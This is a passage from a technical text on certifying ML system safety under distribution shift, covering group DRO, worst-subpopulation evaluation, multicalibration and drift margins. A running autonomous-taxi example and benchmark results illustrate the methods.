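If the distance limit allows all shares, a search that starts near k = r = 0 stops at 0.8 and misses the maximum of 1 at k = r = 1, so a certificate based on it would be too low. With only two groups and two labels, a careful search over k can avoid this problem. Kang and colleagues compared their certificates with losses on 30,000 randomly generated distributions and found that the bound was usually tight.

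A safety requirement would be better without the fairness condition. Real deployments rarely have equal label shares in every group, and if no such distribution lies within the distance limit, the method gives no certificate. Without the condition, the optimization can vary the shares q_{s,y} directly. The objective is then linear and the problem is convex. Its optimal value is the highest average risk over a Hellinger set, which is what the mixture-robust predicate needs.

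The experiments used small networks on six datasets. The task on the Adult dataset is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For this task, Kang and colleagues compared a trained network with a hypothetical one whose error rate in each of the four subpopulations equals the trained network's overall error rate. The table gives the certified upper bounds on the error rate.

| Hellinger distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
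|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only shares change, trained network | 0.182 | 0.243 | 0.297 | 0.349 | 0.397 |
| Only shares change, equal error rates | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Cases within groups also change, trained network | 0.274 | 0.414 | 0.559 | 0.701 | 0.828 |
| Cases within groups also change, equal error rates | 0.266 | 0.407 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.824 |

When only the subpopulations' shares change, the bound stays at 14.8% at every distance if error rates are equal, but the trained network's bound more than doubles from the smallest distance to the largest.

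The last two rows come from a second version of the method, which also allows the cases inside each subpopulation to change. It uses the mean and variance of the loss in each subpopulation and assumes the loss has an upper limit. It handles the products of shares by dividing their range into small cells and taking the least favourable values in each. This makes the bound valid but not tight, so part of the increase over the first version may come from this approximation.

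Equal error rates help very little in this version, lowering the bound by 0.8 percentage points at a distance of 0.1 and by 0.4 points at 0.5. The certificate uses no information about which cases within a subpopulation are likely to become more common, so it has to allow for a shift towards the ones the network gets wrong.

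## Training for the worst group with group distributionally robust optimisation

The taxi in the running example fails on 2% of snowy trips. Testing and proof won't lower that rate, so engineers have to change the system, usually by retraining it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data, so a group that supplies 2% of the data gets only 2% of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss on the group where that loss is highest.

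### The objective and the algorithm

Let θ stand for the parameters that training can change, and L_g(θ) for the mean loss on training examples from group g. The loss is a smooth measure of error that stands in for the failure rate, which is hard to minimise directly. Group DRO looks for the θ that achieves

min_θ max_g L_g(θ).

By the corner argument, this equals

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ),

where q can be any mixture of the groups. The second form describes a game in which one player picks θ to lower the loss and an opponent picks q to raise it.

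The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues alternates between the two players. It starts with equal weights q_g and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group g, with equal probability for every group, and then a training example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η_q is a step size. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to one again.
3. Change θ by −η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, which is an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

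Suppose the taxi has a single setting θ for how cautiously it drives, which it must use in all weather. The best value is 0 in clear weather (A), 0.2 in rain (B) and 1 in snow (C), and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. With the nominal shares of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, ordinary training gives θ = 0.08 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.036. The loss is 0.001 in A, 0.027 in B and 0.929 in C.

If group DRO starts from that setting with η_q = 1 and η_θ = 0.2, and the first draw is C, the algorithm multiplies C's weight by e^0.929, or about 2.53, raising it from 0.333 to 0.844. Dividing by the new total weight of 1.511 gives 0.559. The gradient of C's loss is −2 × (1 − 0.036) = −1.928, so θ rises by 0.2 × 0.559 × 1.928 = 0.215.

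If the second draw is A, the loss is 0.251² = 0.063, and A's weight rises only from 0.221 to 0.232. The gradient is 2 × 0.251 = 0.503, so θ falls by 0.2 × 0.232 × 0.503 = 0.023.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | θ | Loss in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.036 | 0.929 |
| After drawing C | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.559 | 0.251 | 0.560 |
| After drawing A | 0.232 | 0.217 | 0.551 | 0.228 | 0.596 |

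The step towards C's best setting is about nine times as long as the step back towards A's. Over many small updates, the average of θ approaches 0.5, where A and C both have a loss of 0.25. B has a loss of only 0.09 there, so its weight shrinks towards zero.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that after T updates the average of the parameters has a worst-group loss within a constant times 1/√T of the lowest possible. The proof doesn't cover their experiments with neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, but the algorithm was stable there and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. An earlier version, used by Oren and colleagues, picks the group with the worst average loss at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

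Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, reduced the data that the guarantee requires. Their algorithm draws the next group according to the current weights and takes a gradient step without scaling it. Groups with low weights are drawn rarely, so the algorithm divides a group's loss by its weight q_g before updating that weight, which makes the update correct on average. Going from 5 groups to 50 multiplies the number of examples needed for a given error by at least 100 under the earlier guarantee, but by at most 10 under the best of the new ones. Soma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their results also assume convex losses.

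### When the network fits every training example

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO in 2019 on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually agrees with the right answer. Each group is a combination of an answer and a cue. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples.

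| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

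Group DRO alone improved performance on the worst group on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. With standard settings, both kinds of training produced networks that classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Losses are never negative, so an average loss of zero means zero loss in every group. A network that reaches zero loss is optimal under both objectives, and group DRO has no high-loss group left to correct.

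The same holds approximately when the loss is merely small, because a group's loss is at most the average loss divided by the group's share. The smallest group in Waterbirds has a share of about 1.2%, so its loss is at most 86 times the average and approaches zero as the average does. The network may have fitted the 56 waterbirds on land by memorising those photographs, which doesn't help it with new ones.

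Early stopping keeps the network from fitting every example, so the objective determines which groups it gets wrong. On the two image datasets, Sagawa and colleagues trained for one pass through the data instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on these datasets. On Waterbirds with this penalty, accuracy on the worst group's training examples was 35.7% after ordinary training and 97.5% after group DRO. On new photographs, it was 21.3% and 84.6%. Regularisation (the general term for such restrictions) therefore hurt the worst group when training still minimised the average loss.

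Small groups have a further disadvantage, because a network's accuracy drops more between training and new examples when a group has few training examples. In the Waterbirds model trained with the penalty and group DRO, the drop was 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues allow for this by minimising

max_g [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g],

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that they choose by trial on validation data. With C = 2, a group of 56 examples gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 5,600 gets 0.027. The additions don't depend on θ, so they would make no difference to the average loss. In group DRO, they make the algorithm move weight to a small group before its training loss is the highest.

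The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the worst group gained only 1.1 points. With C = 4 on Waterbirds, the adjustment overcompensated, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

### Simpler ways to protect small groups

Engineers could also give each group a fixed weight and minimise the weighted average loss. In the taxi example, equal weights give θ = 0.4 and a loss of 0.36 in snow, compared with 0.25 for group DRO. Weights of one half each on A and C would give the group DRO answer. Sagawa and colleagues prove that weights giving the group DRO answer always exist when the losses are convex and the set of possible parameters is convex and bounded. But finding them is as hard as solving the original problem, and for non-convex losses there may be none. In one of their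 examples, with two data points, group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.

In their experiments, they compared group DRO with training that draws equally often from every group, after tuning both.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
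| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the image datasets but failed on MultiNLI, where it seemed to overemphasise the rarest group. But Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) later reported, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, that balancing groups or classes by discarding or reweighting data matched the best methods then available. It was also faster and had no extra settings to tune. They found that group labels matter most for choosing between trained models and much less during training. A company with few labelled snowy trips might therefore do best to keep them for validation.

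Retraining only the last layer of a network takes even less computation. Engineers train the whole network in the ordinary way, then reset the last layer and retrain it on held-out data. Earlier work had found, surprisingly, that this helps the worst group even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They found that last-layer retraining brought a large improvement when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but none when the balance was the same. Two retraining methods that seemed to work without balancing the groups turned out to balance them indirectly. The experiments didn't support the researchers' initial hypothesis, which was that the features of the training examples collapse onto the average for their class,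 so that large groups dominate, and that fresh data counteract this.

Hill and colleagues' result suggests that many rival methods work because they increase the influence of small groups. This helps only if the network can do better on those groups. Pfohl and colleagues' 2021 clinical comparison found that, with few exceptions, no alternative they tried, including group DRO, did better across patient groups than ordinary training on all the data. They concluded that improving predictions for particular groups might require more data or less noisy data. The results may differ from those on Waterbirds partly because a network can learn to ignore that dataset's misleading cue, while some patients' outcomes are harder to predict.

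Boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, are another alternative, but their performance depends on the dataset. Kim and colleagues compared XGBoost, a popular version, with five robust methods. On income data from three US states, with training and testing in different states, XGBoost had a worst-group accuracy of 64.3% and beat four of the robust methods. On a separate set of five tabular benchmarks, it averaged 46.0%, and four of the robust methods did better.

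### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly applies the group DRO objective to pretrained models. Kim and colleagues adapt TabPFN, which predicts by weighting the labelled examples it is given. They change only the 8,320 parameters that adjust these weights, or 0.016% of the model, and estimate the groups by clustering because they assume no group labels are available. Average worst-group accuracy across the five benchmarks rose from 47.9% to 72.6%.

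The objective accounts for this gain. Kim and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 47.3% when they trained the same 8,320 parameters to minimise the average loss. Training the whole model gave 48.0% with the average loss and 69.0% with group DRO. In their simulation with two common and two rare groups, examples from the same group made up 23% of the weight for a typical rare-group case before the adaptation and 56% afterwards.

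Gains were smaller on the income data, where worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1% when training and testing used data from the same state. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* reports a much larger effect on a different income task. When the data shifted between training and testing, worst-group accuracy was 8% after ordinary training, 56% with group DRO and 61% with a method that also allows for changes within groups. The difference between the last two is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that the newer method is better.

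Developers often use GRPO to train language models to reason. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the average for that question. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none is above average and the training loss is zero. An algorithm that gives more weight to groups with high loss therefore can't distinguish a task the model has mastered from one it always fails.

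*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights according to the score on each task instead of the loss. Questions on which all answers score the same contribute nothing to the update, so a hard task can get a high weight and still have little influence. The sampler compensates by keeping the intended proportion of each task among the questions that do contribute. Even so, strict worst-task training put nearly all the weight on whichever task was currently worst and almost ignored an arithmetic puzzle for long periods. The method prevents this by also taking into account how fast each task is improving. In experiments with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, worst-task accuracy was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with standard GRPO, and average accuracy remained competitive.

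Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group maths problems by how often the model currently solves them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, their method raised the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, measured over whole benchmarks, from 62.0% to 67.6%. Two smaller models had similar gains. In what they call a toy study, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. Their difficulty groups are useful for directing training but can't serve in a safety predicate, because the group of problems that the model solves less than a tenth of the time always has a failure rate of about 90% or more. Improving the model only makes that group smaller.

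*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (October 2026) covers three common ways of training language models. Zang, Dong and colleagues keep a running average of the recent loss for each data source. They add a bonus for sources that training hasn't used lately, since their true losses may have changed, and train next on the source with the highest total. The table compares this rule with sampling all sources equally, and its averages give every source the same weight.

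| Type of training | Model | Worst source, equal sampling | Worst source, new rule | Average, equal sampling | Average, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 28.5% | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| Imitating example answers | Llama3.1-8B | 22.1% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| Learning from preferences | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Learning from preferences | Llama3.2-3B | 73.8% | 77.4% | 81.1% | 81.9% |
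| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9% | 21.8% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | GLM4-9B | 77.9% | 84.9% | 84.1% | 87.7% |

The worst source improved in all six settings, by between 1.4 and 7.0 points. The average fell in three of them, by at most 1.5 points. For the third row, Zang and colleagues report three runs with a mean gain of 2.6 points and a spread of about 1 point, so some of the smaller gains may be partly chance. A rival method that measures regret against a specialist model for each source scored slightly higher in that row, at 80.3%, but it takes much more compute because it requires training all the specialists first.

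These three studies used language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They show that the worst-group objective works with current training methods, but not how large the gains would be for a frontier model, whose developers mix many more sources of data.

### Testing the trained system

A low worst-group loss on the training data is no evidence that the system meets the predicate. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, the network classified every training photograph correctly. If someone mistook the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land for independent tests, the failure-free bound would put the failure rate in that group below 5.2% with 95% confidence, and the bounds for the other groups would be lower still. But the network misclassified 40% of new photographs in its worst group.

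The convergence theorems don't fill this gap because they concern how close training comes to the lowest achievable worst-group loss, which may still be far too high. In the taxi example, no value of θ brings the largest loss below 0.25.

Validation data can't supply the bound either once engineers have used them to choose the model. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, used theirs to choose the stopping point, the penalty strength and the constant C. Engineers therefore need three separate sets of examples from every group: one for training, one for choosing between models and one for calculating the held-out bound. Shifty runs its safety test on separate data for the same reason.

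This division is hardest for the groups that need it most. Suppose the taxi company has labelled records of 3,500 distinct snowy situations that it can replay in a simulator. Showing a failure rate below 0.001 takes 2,996 tests without a failure, which leaves about 500 situations for training and model selection. Training on more of them would probably make the taxi safer, but too few would remain to show that its failure rate is below 0.001.

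Benchmark results also fall far short of safety requirements. Sagawa and colleagues reported a best worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds. That is a failure rate of 8.6%, or 86 times the threshold of τ = 0.001 in the running example. Group DRO can reduce the imbalance between groups, but a system that has to meet that threshold in snow will probably also need better sensors, more data or a rule against driving in the worst conditions.

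### The cost to other groups

Improving the worst group often makes the system worse elsewhere. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO lowered average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares in the training data, from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. Kim and colleagues report a mean that counts all groups equally, which rose from 73.8% to 79.3% on the five benchmarks. Such a mean can give a more favourable impression, because gains in small groups can raise it even if most people get worse predictions.

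For the taxis, halving the failure rate in snow would prevent 20 failures per 100,000 trips at the nominal mixture. Clear-weather trips are 45 times as common, so a rise in their failure rate from 0.0001 to about 0.00032 would cancel this gain. A passenger could reasonably object to a change that leaves the total number of failures the same or higher.

Critics of equality as a goal make a stronger objection, known as levelling down, which is that groups can be made equal by harming those who are better off without helping anyone. A limit on the difference between groups has this defect. Ramesh and colleagues start from a limit on the difference in score between any two tasks, which a model could meet by getting worse at its best task. The worst-group objective doesn't reward this, because its value improves only when the worst group improves.

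But the objective doesn't penalise it either. In the taxi example, the loss in rain could rise from 0.09 to 0.25 without changing the maximum. A lexicographic rule removes this indifference by minimising the largest group loss, then the second largest among the solutions that remain, and so on. Soma and colleagues show how to approximate the rule by giving the largest loss a very high weight, the next largest a much lower one, and so on.

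The predicate also requires less than group DRO delivers, since each group's risk only has to be below a threshold, not as low as possible. Engineers can therefore minimise the average risk subject to a limit on each group's risk. Alternatively, they can minimise the worst average risk over the plausible set W. The table compares these choices for the taxi's caution setting, where W limits rain to 12% of trips and snow to 4%.

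| Training objective | θ | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C | Average at nominal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at nominal shares | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.929 | 0.022 |
| Worst mixture in W | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.876 | 0.023 |
| Average, with no group above 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.092 |
| Worst group | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.237 |

Training for the worst group multiplies the nominal average by almost eleven, whereas training for W raises it by about 4%. But training for W protects passengers in snow very little, because W never gives them more than 4% of the weight. It is the right choice if the requirement limits total harm, but not if every passenger is entitled to a minimum level of safety. The algorithms of Soma and colleagues can handle restricted sets of mixtures, but only if the set contains the equal mixture, which W excludes.

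These trade-offs all arise because the taxi has to use one setting in all weather. If it could recognise snow and drive more cautiously only then, its loss could be zero in every group. Real systems fall between these two cases, which may explain why the average rose in half of the settings that Zang and colleagues tried. When the average falls, engineers should check whether more information or capacity would let the system treat the groups differently before they ask one group to accept more risk for another's benefit.

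Worst-group training can also lower worst-group accuracy. On the income data for Massachusetts, TabPFN already had a worst-group accuracy of 77.0%, the highest of the three states. After Kim and colleagues adapted it with group DRO, worst-group accuracy fell to 70.9% and the mean over groups fell from 83.0% to 80.0%. The clusters used in training may not have matched the groups used in evaluation. A developer who had compared the two versions on held-out data from each group would have kept the original.

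## When the groups are too coarse or change from within

Group A in the running example contains every trip in clear weather, including a few on which the taxi drives straight into a low sun. Suppose these glare trips make up 0.1% of group A, and the taxi fails on 10% of them and never on the others. Then R_A = 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, the rate assumed so far. Now the company starts a commuter service on an east-west road, and glare trips grow to 2% of the group. R_A rises to 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, twice the threshold, although the shares of A, B and C and the way the taxi drives have not changed.

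A group is therefore a mixture too. If v_h is the share of group g's cases that are of kind h, and R_{g,h} is the failure rate for that kind, then

R_g = Σ_h v_h R_{g,h}.

The group risk can change whenever these inner shares change, unless every kind of case in the group has the same risk. In the example, the average over all trips reaches the threshold once glare trips make up about 0.62% of group A, and an operator who tracked only the weather would not notice the change.

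Ordinary testing gives little warning. A set of 20,000 clear-weather tests would contain about 20 glare trips and two failures. The measured failure rate of 0.0001 would look excellent, and only an engineer who examined the two failures would have a chance of noticing the role of glare.

### Splitting the groups further

The company can make glare a fourth group if someone thinks of it, but nobody can split the trips by every attribute that might matter. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and twenty define more than a million. At 2,996 failure-free tests per group, the company would need about 3.1 million tests for ten attributes and more than three billion for twenty.

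Checking one attribute at a time is easier than checking combinations, but it can miss variation in a model's errors. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give an example with warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. A dose-prediction model's errors vary significantly across combinations of age and race, in ways that neither attribute reveals alone. But with data on 4,788 patients, splitting by every combination of ten yes-or-no attributes would leave fewer than five patients per group on average.

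Splitting groups also makes the worst-group predicate stricter. A group's risk is the average of the risks of its parts, so its riskiest part is at least as risky as the whole. If engineers kept splitting until each group held one exact situation, in which the taxi either fails or doesn't, the predicate would allow no failures. They have to stop before then, at a point that should depend on which kinds of cases could plausibly become common together.

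### Every subpopulation above a minimum size

Instead of naming groups, a specifier can require the bound for every subpopulation that makes up at least a share a of all cases. This is the cap κ = 1/a, applied to individual cases instead of groups. If each case either fails or doesn't, and the average failure rate is r, the worst such subpopulation contains as many of the failures as will fit. Its failure rate is

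min(1, r/a).

With a = 5%, the example's average of 0.00053 becomes 0.0106, more than ten times the threshold. The system would pass only if a were at least 53%.

This bound is too pessimistic, because no change in the weather or the customers would select exactly the failed trips. Subbaswamy et al. and Li et al. therefore consider only subpopulations defined by chosen variables Z, such as the weather and the position of the sun. Let μ(Z) be the failure rate among cases with the same values of Z. The worst-case failure rate is the average of μ(Z) over the share a of cases where μ(Z) is highest, which is a tail average of risks rather than outcomes.

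The table gives the worst failure rate in the taxi example for three choices of Z.

| Minimum share | Z is the weather | Z is weather and glare | Any selection of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00096 | 0.00106 | 0.00106 |
| 5% | 0.0083 | 0.0101 | 0.0106 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.092 | 0.53 |

Adding glare to Z makes little difference when the minimum share is 5%, but it raises the worst case more than fourfold when the minimum share is 0.1%. This works even if nobody suspects glare in advance, as long as the records contain variables that determine it, such as time of day and direction of travel.

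Li and colleagues suggest basing a on the size of the smallest group the developer wants to protect. For example, a hospital might want good warfarin predictions for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data. At that size, the prediction loss was up to six times the average for both a simple linear model and more complex ones. A developer who can't settle on a value can instead report the smallest a at which the system still passes. For the taxi, with Z as the weather, this is about 48%.

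The worst case can't be computed directly from the data, which record whether each trip failed but not the failure rate μ(Z). Li and colleagues fit a model on part of the data to predict the loss from Z. They use its predictions to pick out the worst share a of the remaining cases, then correct the predicted loss by comparing it with the actual loss in those cases. They repeat this with the parts swapped and average the results.

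Subbaswamy and colleagues make a similar correction but estimate the cut-off for the worst cases separately. Li and colleagues argue that the proof for this version is wrong and that the estimate doesn't remove the bias as claimed. The objection may matter more for the proof than for the estimate. Exactly a share a of cases lies above the true cut-off, so the effects of a small error in the cut-off cancel to first order.

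Small subpopulations are difficult for either method. The standard error roughly doubles when a is halved. Subbaswamy and colleagues also warn that a fitted model may smooth over a rare region with high loss and so underestimate the worst case. For example, it could easily smooth over twenty glare trips among 20,000 clear-weather trips.

### Two tests on later or different data

Li and colleagues tested whether their measure helps choose a model for future use. They used four models that classify satellite images into 62 types of land use. They compared the models on images taken up to 2013, then checked them on images from 2016 to 2018. One model was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The others were initially trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of photographs.

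| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, trained for stability across domains | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

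On the earlier images, the DenseNet trained for stability had the lowest average loss. The CLIP-based model did best on the worst-case measure, with Z as the recorded place, time and cloud cover, and its lead grew as the minimum share shrank. It also did best on the later images, especially in Africa, where all four models were weakest. This is one comparison of four models, and CLIP already had a reputation for robustness. The CLIP-based model also got 62% of the later African images wrong, so choosing by the worst-case measure gave the best of the four models but didn't show that any of them was good enough.

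Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their estimate against a second hospital. They evaluated a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 10,000 patients from Hospital A, where clinicians ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients. Hospital B had similar patients, but its clinicians ordered the test for 23%. The researchers then searched Hospital A's patients for the subpopulation on which the model performed worst, keeping the mix of demographics and disease fixed. When that subpopulation was 39% of Hospital A's patients, its ordering rate was also 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on it was close to the model's actual accuracy at Hospital B.

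They needed Hospital B's ordering rate to choose the 39% share, but a hospital can supply that rate without collecting any diagnoses. They could also tell from the worst subpopulations what kind of hospital to worry about, because the model did worse where test orders had little connection with the disease, as when clinicians test nearly everyone.

### Outliers and recording errors

Developers can also train a system to do well on every subpopulation above a minimum size, which requires no group labels. If a is the share of the smallest group, the tail average is an upper bound on the worst-group risk, because that group is among the subpopulations it covers. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that this training also tends to concentrate on outliers and mislabelled examples, because these have the highest losses.

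They showed this with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Tail-average training was unstable and did worse than ordinary training. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, 200 at a time, choosing those that an ordinary model fitted worst. Tail-average training became stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, it became unstable again, while ordinary training got only slightly worse.

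Zhai and colleagues' remedy is to ignore the small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each step and take the tail average of the rest. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with the tail average alone and 72.2% with the filter added. But they still used group labels to decide which version of each model to keep, and found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels.

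The filter has a serious drawback for safety work because it could discard rare failures along with errors. Ignoring 0.5% of examples gave the best result on CelebA, and a filter of that size could discard all of the taxi's failures, which occur on only 0.053% of trips. People using the filter should look at the discarded examples before deciding that they are errors, and should not apply it when measuring whether a system is safe.

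Recording errors can also raise the measured failure rate. Suppose the company wrongly records 0.05% of its trips as failures, spread evenly over all weather. If the worst 5% can be any trips, its measured failure rate is 0.0206 instead of 0.0106, because the bound divides the error by 0.05. If Z is the weather, the rate rises only from 0.0083 to 0.0088, because the errors are averaged within each kind of weather.

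### Guarantees for many overlapping subgroups

A specifier can also choose a large class of possibly overlapping subgroups in advance and require a guarantee for each one. The class might contain every set of trips that a short rule can describe, such as "at dusk on a wet road". Li and colleagues cite work by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and by Kearns and colleagues as examples of this approach in fairness research.

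Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a property called multicalibration in 2018. Let p(x) be a forecast of the probability that the system fails on case x. The forecast is calibrated if, among all the cases with forecast v, a fraction of about v fail. It is multicalibrated if the same is true within every subgroup S in the class:

P(failure | x in S and p(x) = v) ≈ v, for every S and every v.

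A forecast of 0.0001 for every clear-weather trip is calibrated within group A, but it isn't multicalibrated if the class of subgroups includes glare trips, because 10% of those fail.

An operator could use such a forecast to decline trips. If the taxi refuses every trip with p(x) above τ, the failure rate among accepted trips in each subgroup is at most τ plus the calibration error. A single forecast would then establish the worst-group predicate for the accepted trips in every subgroup of the class and every blend of those subgroups.

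The amount of data needed depends mostly on the smallest subgroup. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, one or two attributes at a time define 800 subgroups. Every trip belongs to 210 of them, so each test counts toward all 210. Suppose an auditor wants to bound the failure rate in every subgroup at 0.001, with 95% confidence that all 800 bounds hold. Each subgroup then needs about 9,700 tests with no failures. If the attributes are independent and divide the trips evenly, every subgroup contains at least about a quarter of the tests, so about 39,000 tests are enough. A subgroup with a 1% share would raise the total to about 970,000, unless the auditor can create extra tests for it. For this reason, definitions of multicalibration usually allow larger errors in smaller subgroups.

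Searching for bad subgroups can also require too much computation. Eight hundred subgroups are easy to list, but a richer class may contain too many to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is, in general, as hard as a learning problem that is intractable in the worst case, even for some simple classes of rules. In practice, auditors can train a model to predict failures and examine the cases it flags. This may reveal a bad subgroup, but one could still exist if the search finds nothing. Even a perfect search can't identify glare as the cause of a subgroup's failures if the rules use only weather and road type.

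### A margin for drift inside each group

The methods so far change how often the recorded cases occur. They don't allow for snow that is deeper than in any test. To cover that kind of drift, engineers can add a margin m_g to each group risk and require

Σ_g w_g (R_g + m_g) ≤ τ for every w in W.

The example leaves little room for such margins. With B limited to 12% of trips and C to 4%, the worst average risk is 0.000944, so the system would fail if the group risks rose by more than about 6%.

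The margin depends on what kind of drift the engineers allow. If a fraction ε of a group's cases may change into anything, the margin must be ε to be safe, as with contamination by untested cases. About one in 1,100 of group A's trips could then change before the group missed the threshold on its own.

A less pessimistic margin limits how far cases move. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one into the other. If moving a case slightly can't change its failure rate much, a shift with a small Wasserstein distance can't change the average failure rate much either. Suppose tests at several depths show that each extra centimetre of snow adds at most 0.001 to the failure rate. Snow that is 2 cm deeper on average then raises R_C from 0.02 to at most 0.022, and the worst average to 0.00102, just over the threshold. The system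 can tolerate an average increase of about 1.4 cm. This calculation needs evidence about how quickly the failure rate rises with depth, including at depths nobody has tested.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* adds protection against changes within groups to group DRO. Before each update, the algorithm alters every training example to raise its loss, with a penalty of γ per unit of distance. It then gives more weight to the groups whose altered examples have the highest losses. In the experiments on income data, the groups were combinations of race and income, and the mix of education levels changed within them.

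One of these experiments varied the share of more educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. The new method's worst-group accuracy stayed between 60% and 63%, compared with about 40% to 45% for ordinary group DRO. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tried eleven values of γ and plotted the best result, while ordinary group DRO has no such setting, although they report that the results changed little with γ.

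The harder problem for a safety case is interpreting γ. The theory limits the distance that each group may drift, but the algorithm replaces this limit with the penalty, and γ "lacks a physical meaning", according to the paper. A developer therefore can't translate a value of γ into a guarantee about 2 cm of snow. The training may make the system more robust, but engineers still have to establish the margin by testing.

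### Groups inferred from data

If nobody knows which groups matter, an algorithm can try to infer them. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for image and text classifiers. After a short period of ordinary training, it compares the network's representation of each training example with the average representation of its own class and that of the other class. It puts the half of the examples that fit their own class least well into one group and the rest into another. Further training then penalises differences between the two groups. The idea is that a network relying on a misleading cue will fit examples badly when they contradict that cue, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

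Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% over three benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The figures for earlier methods come from their own papers, so the experimental conditions differ.

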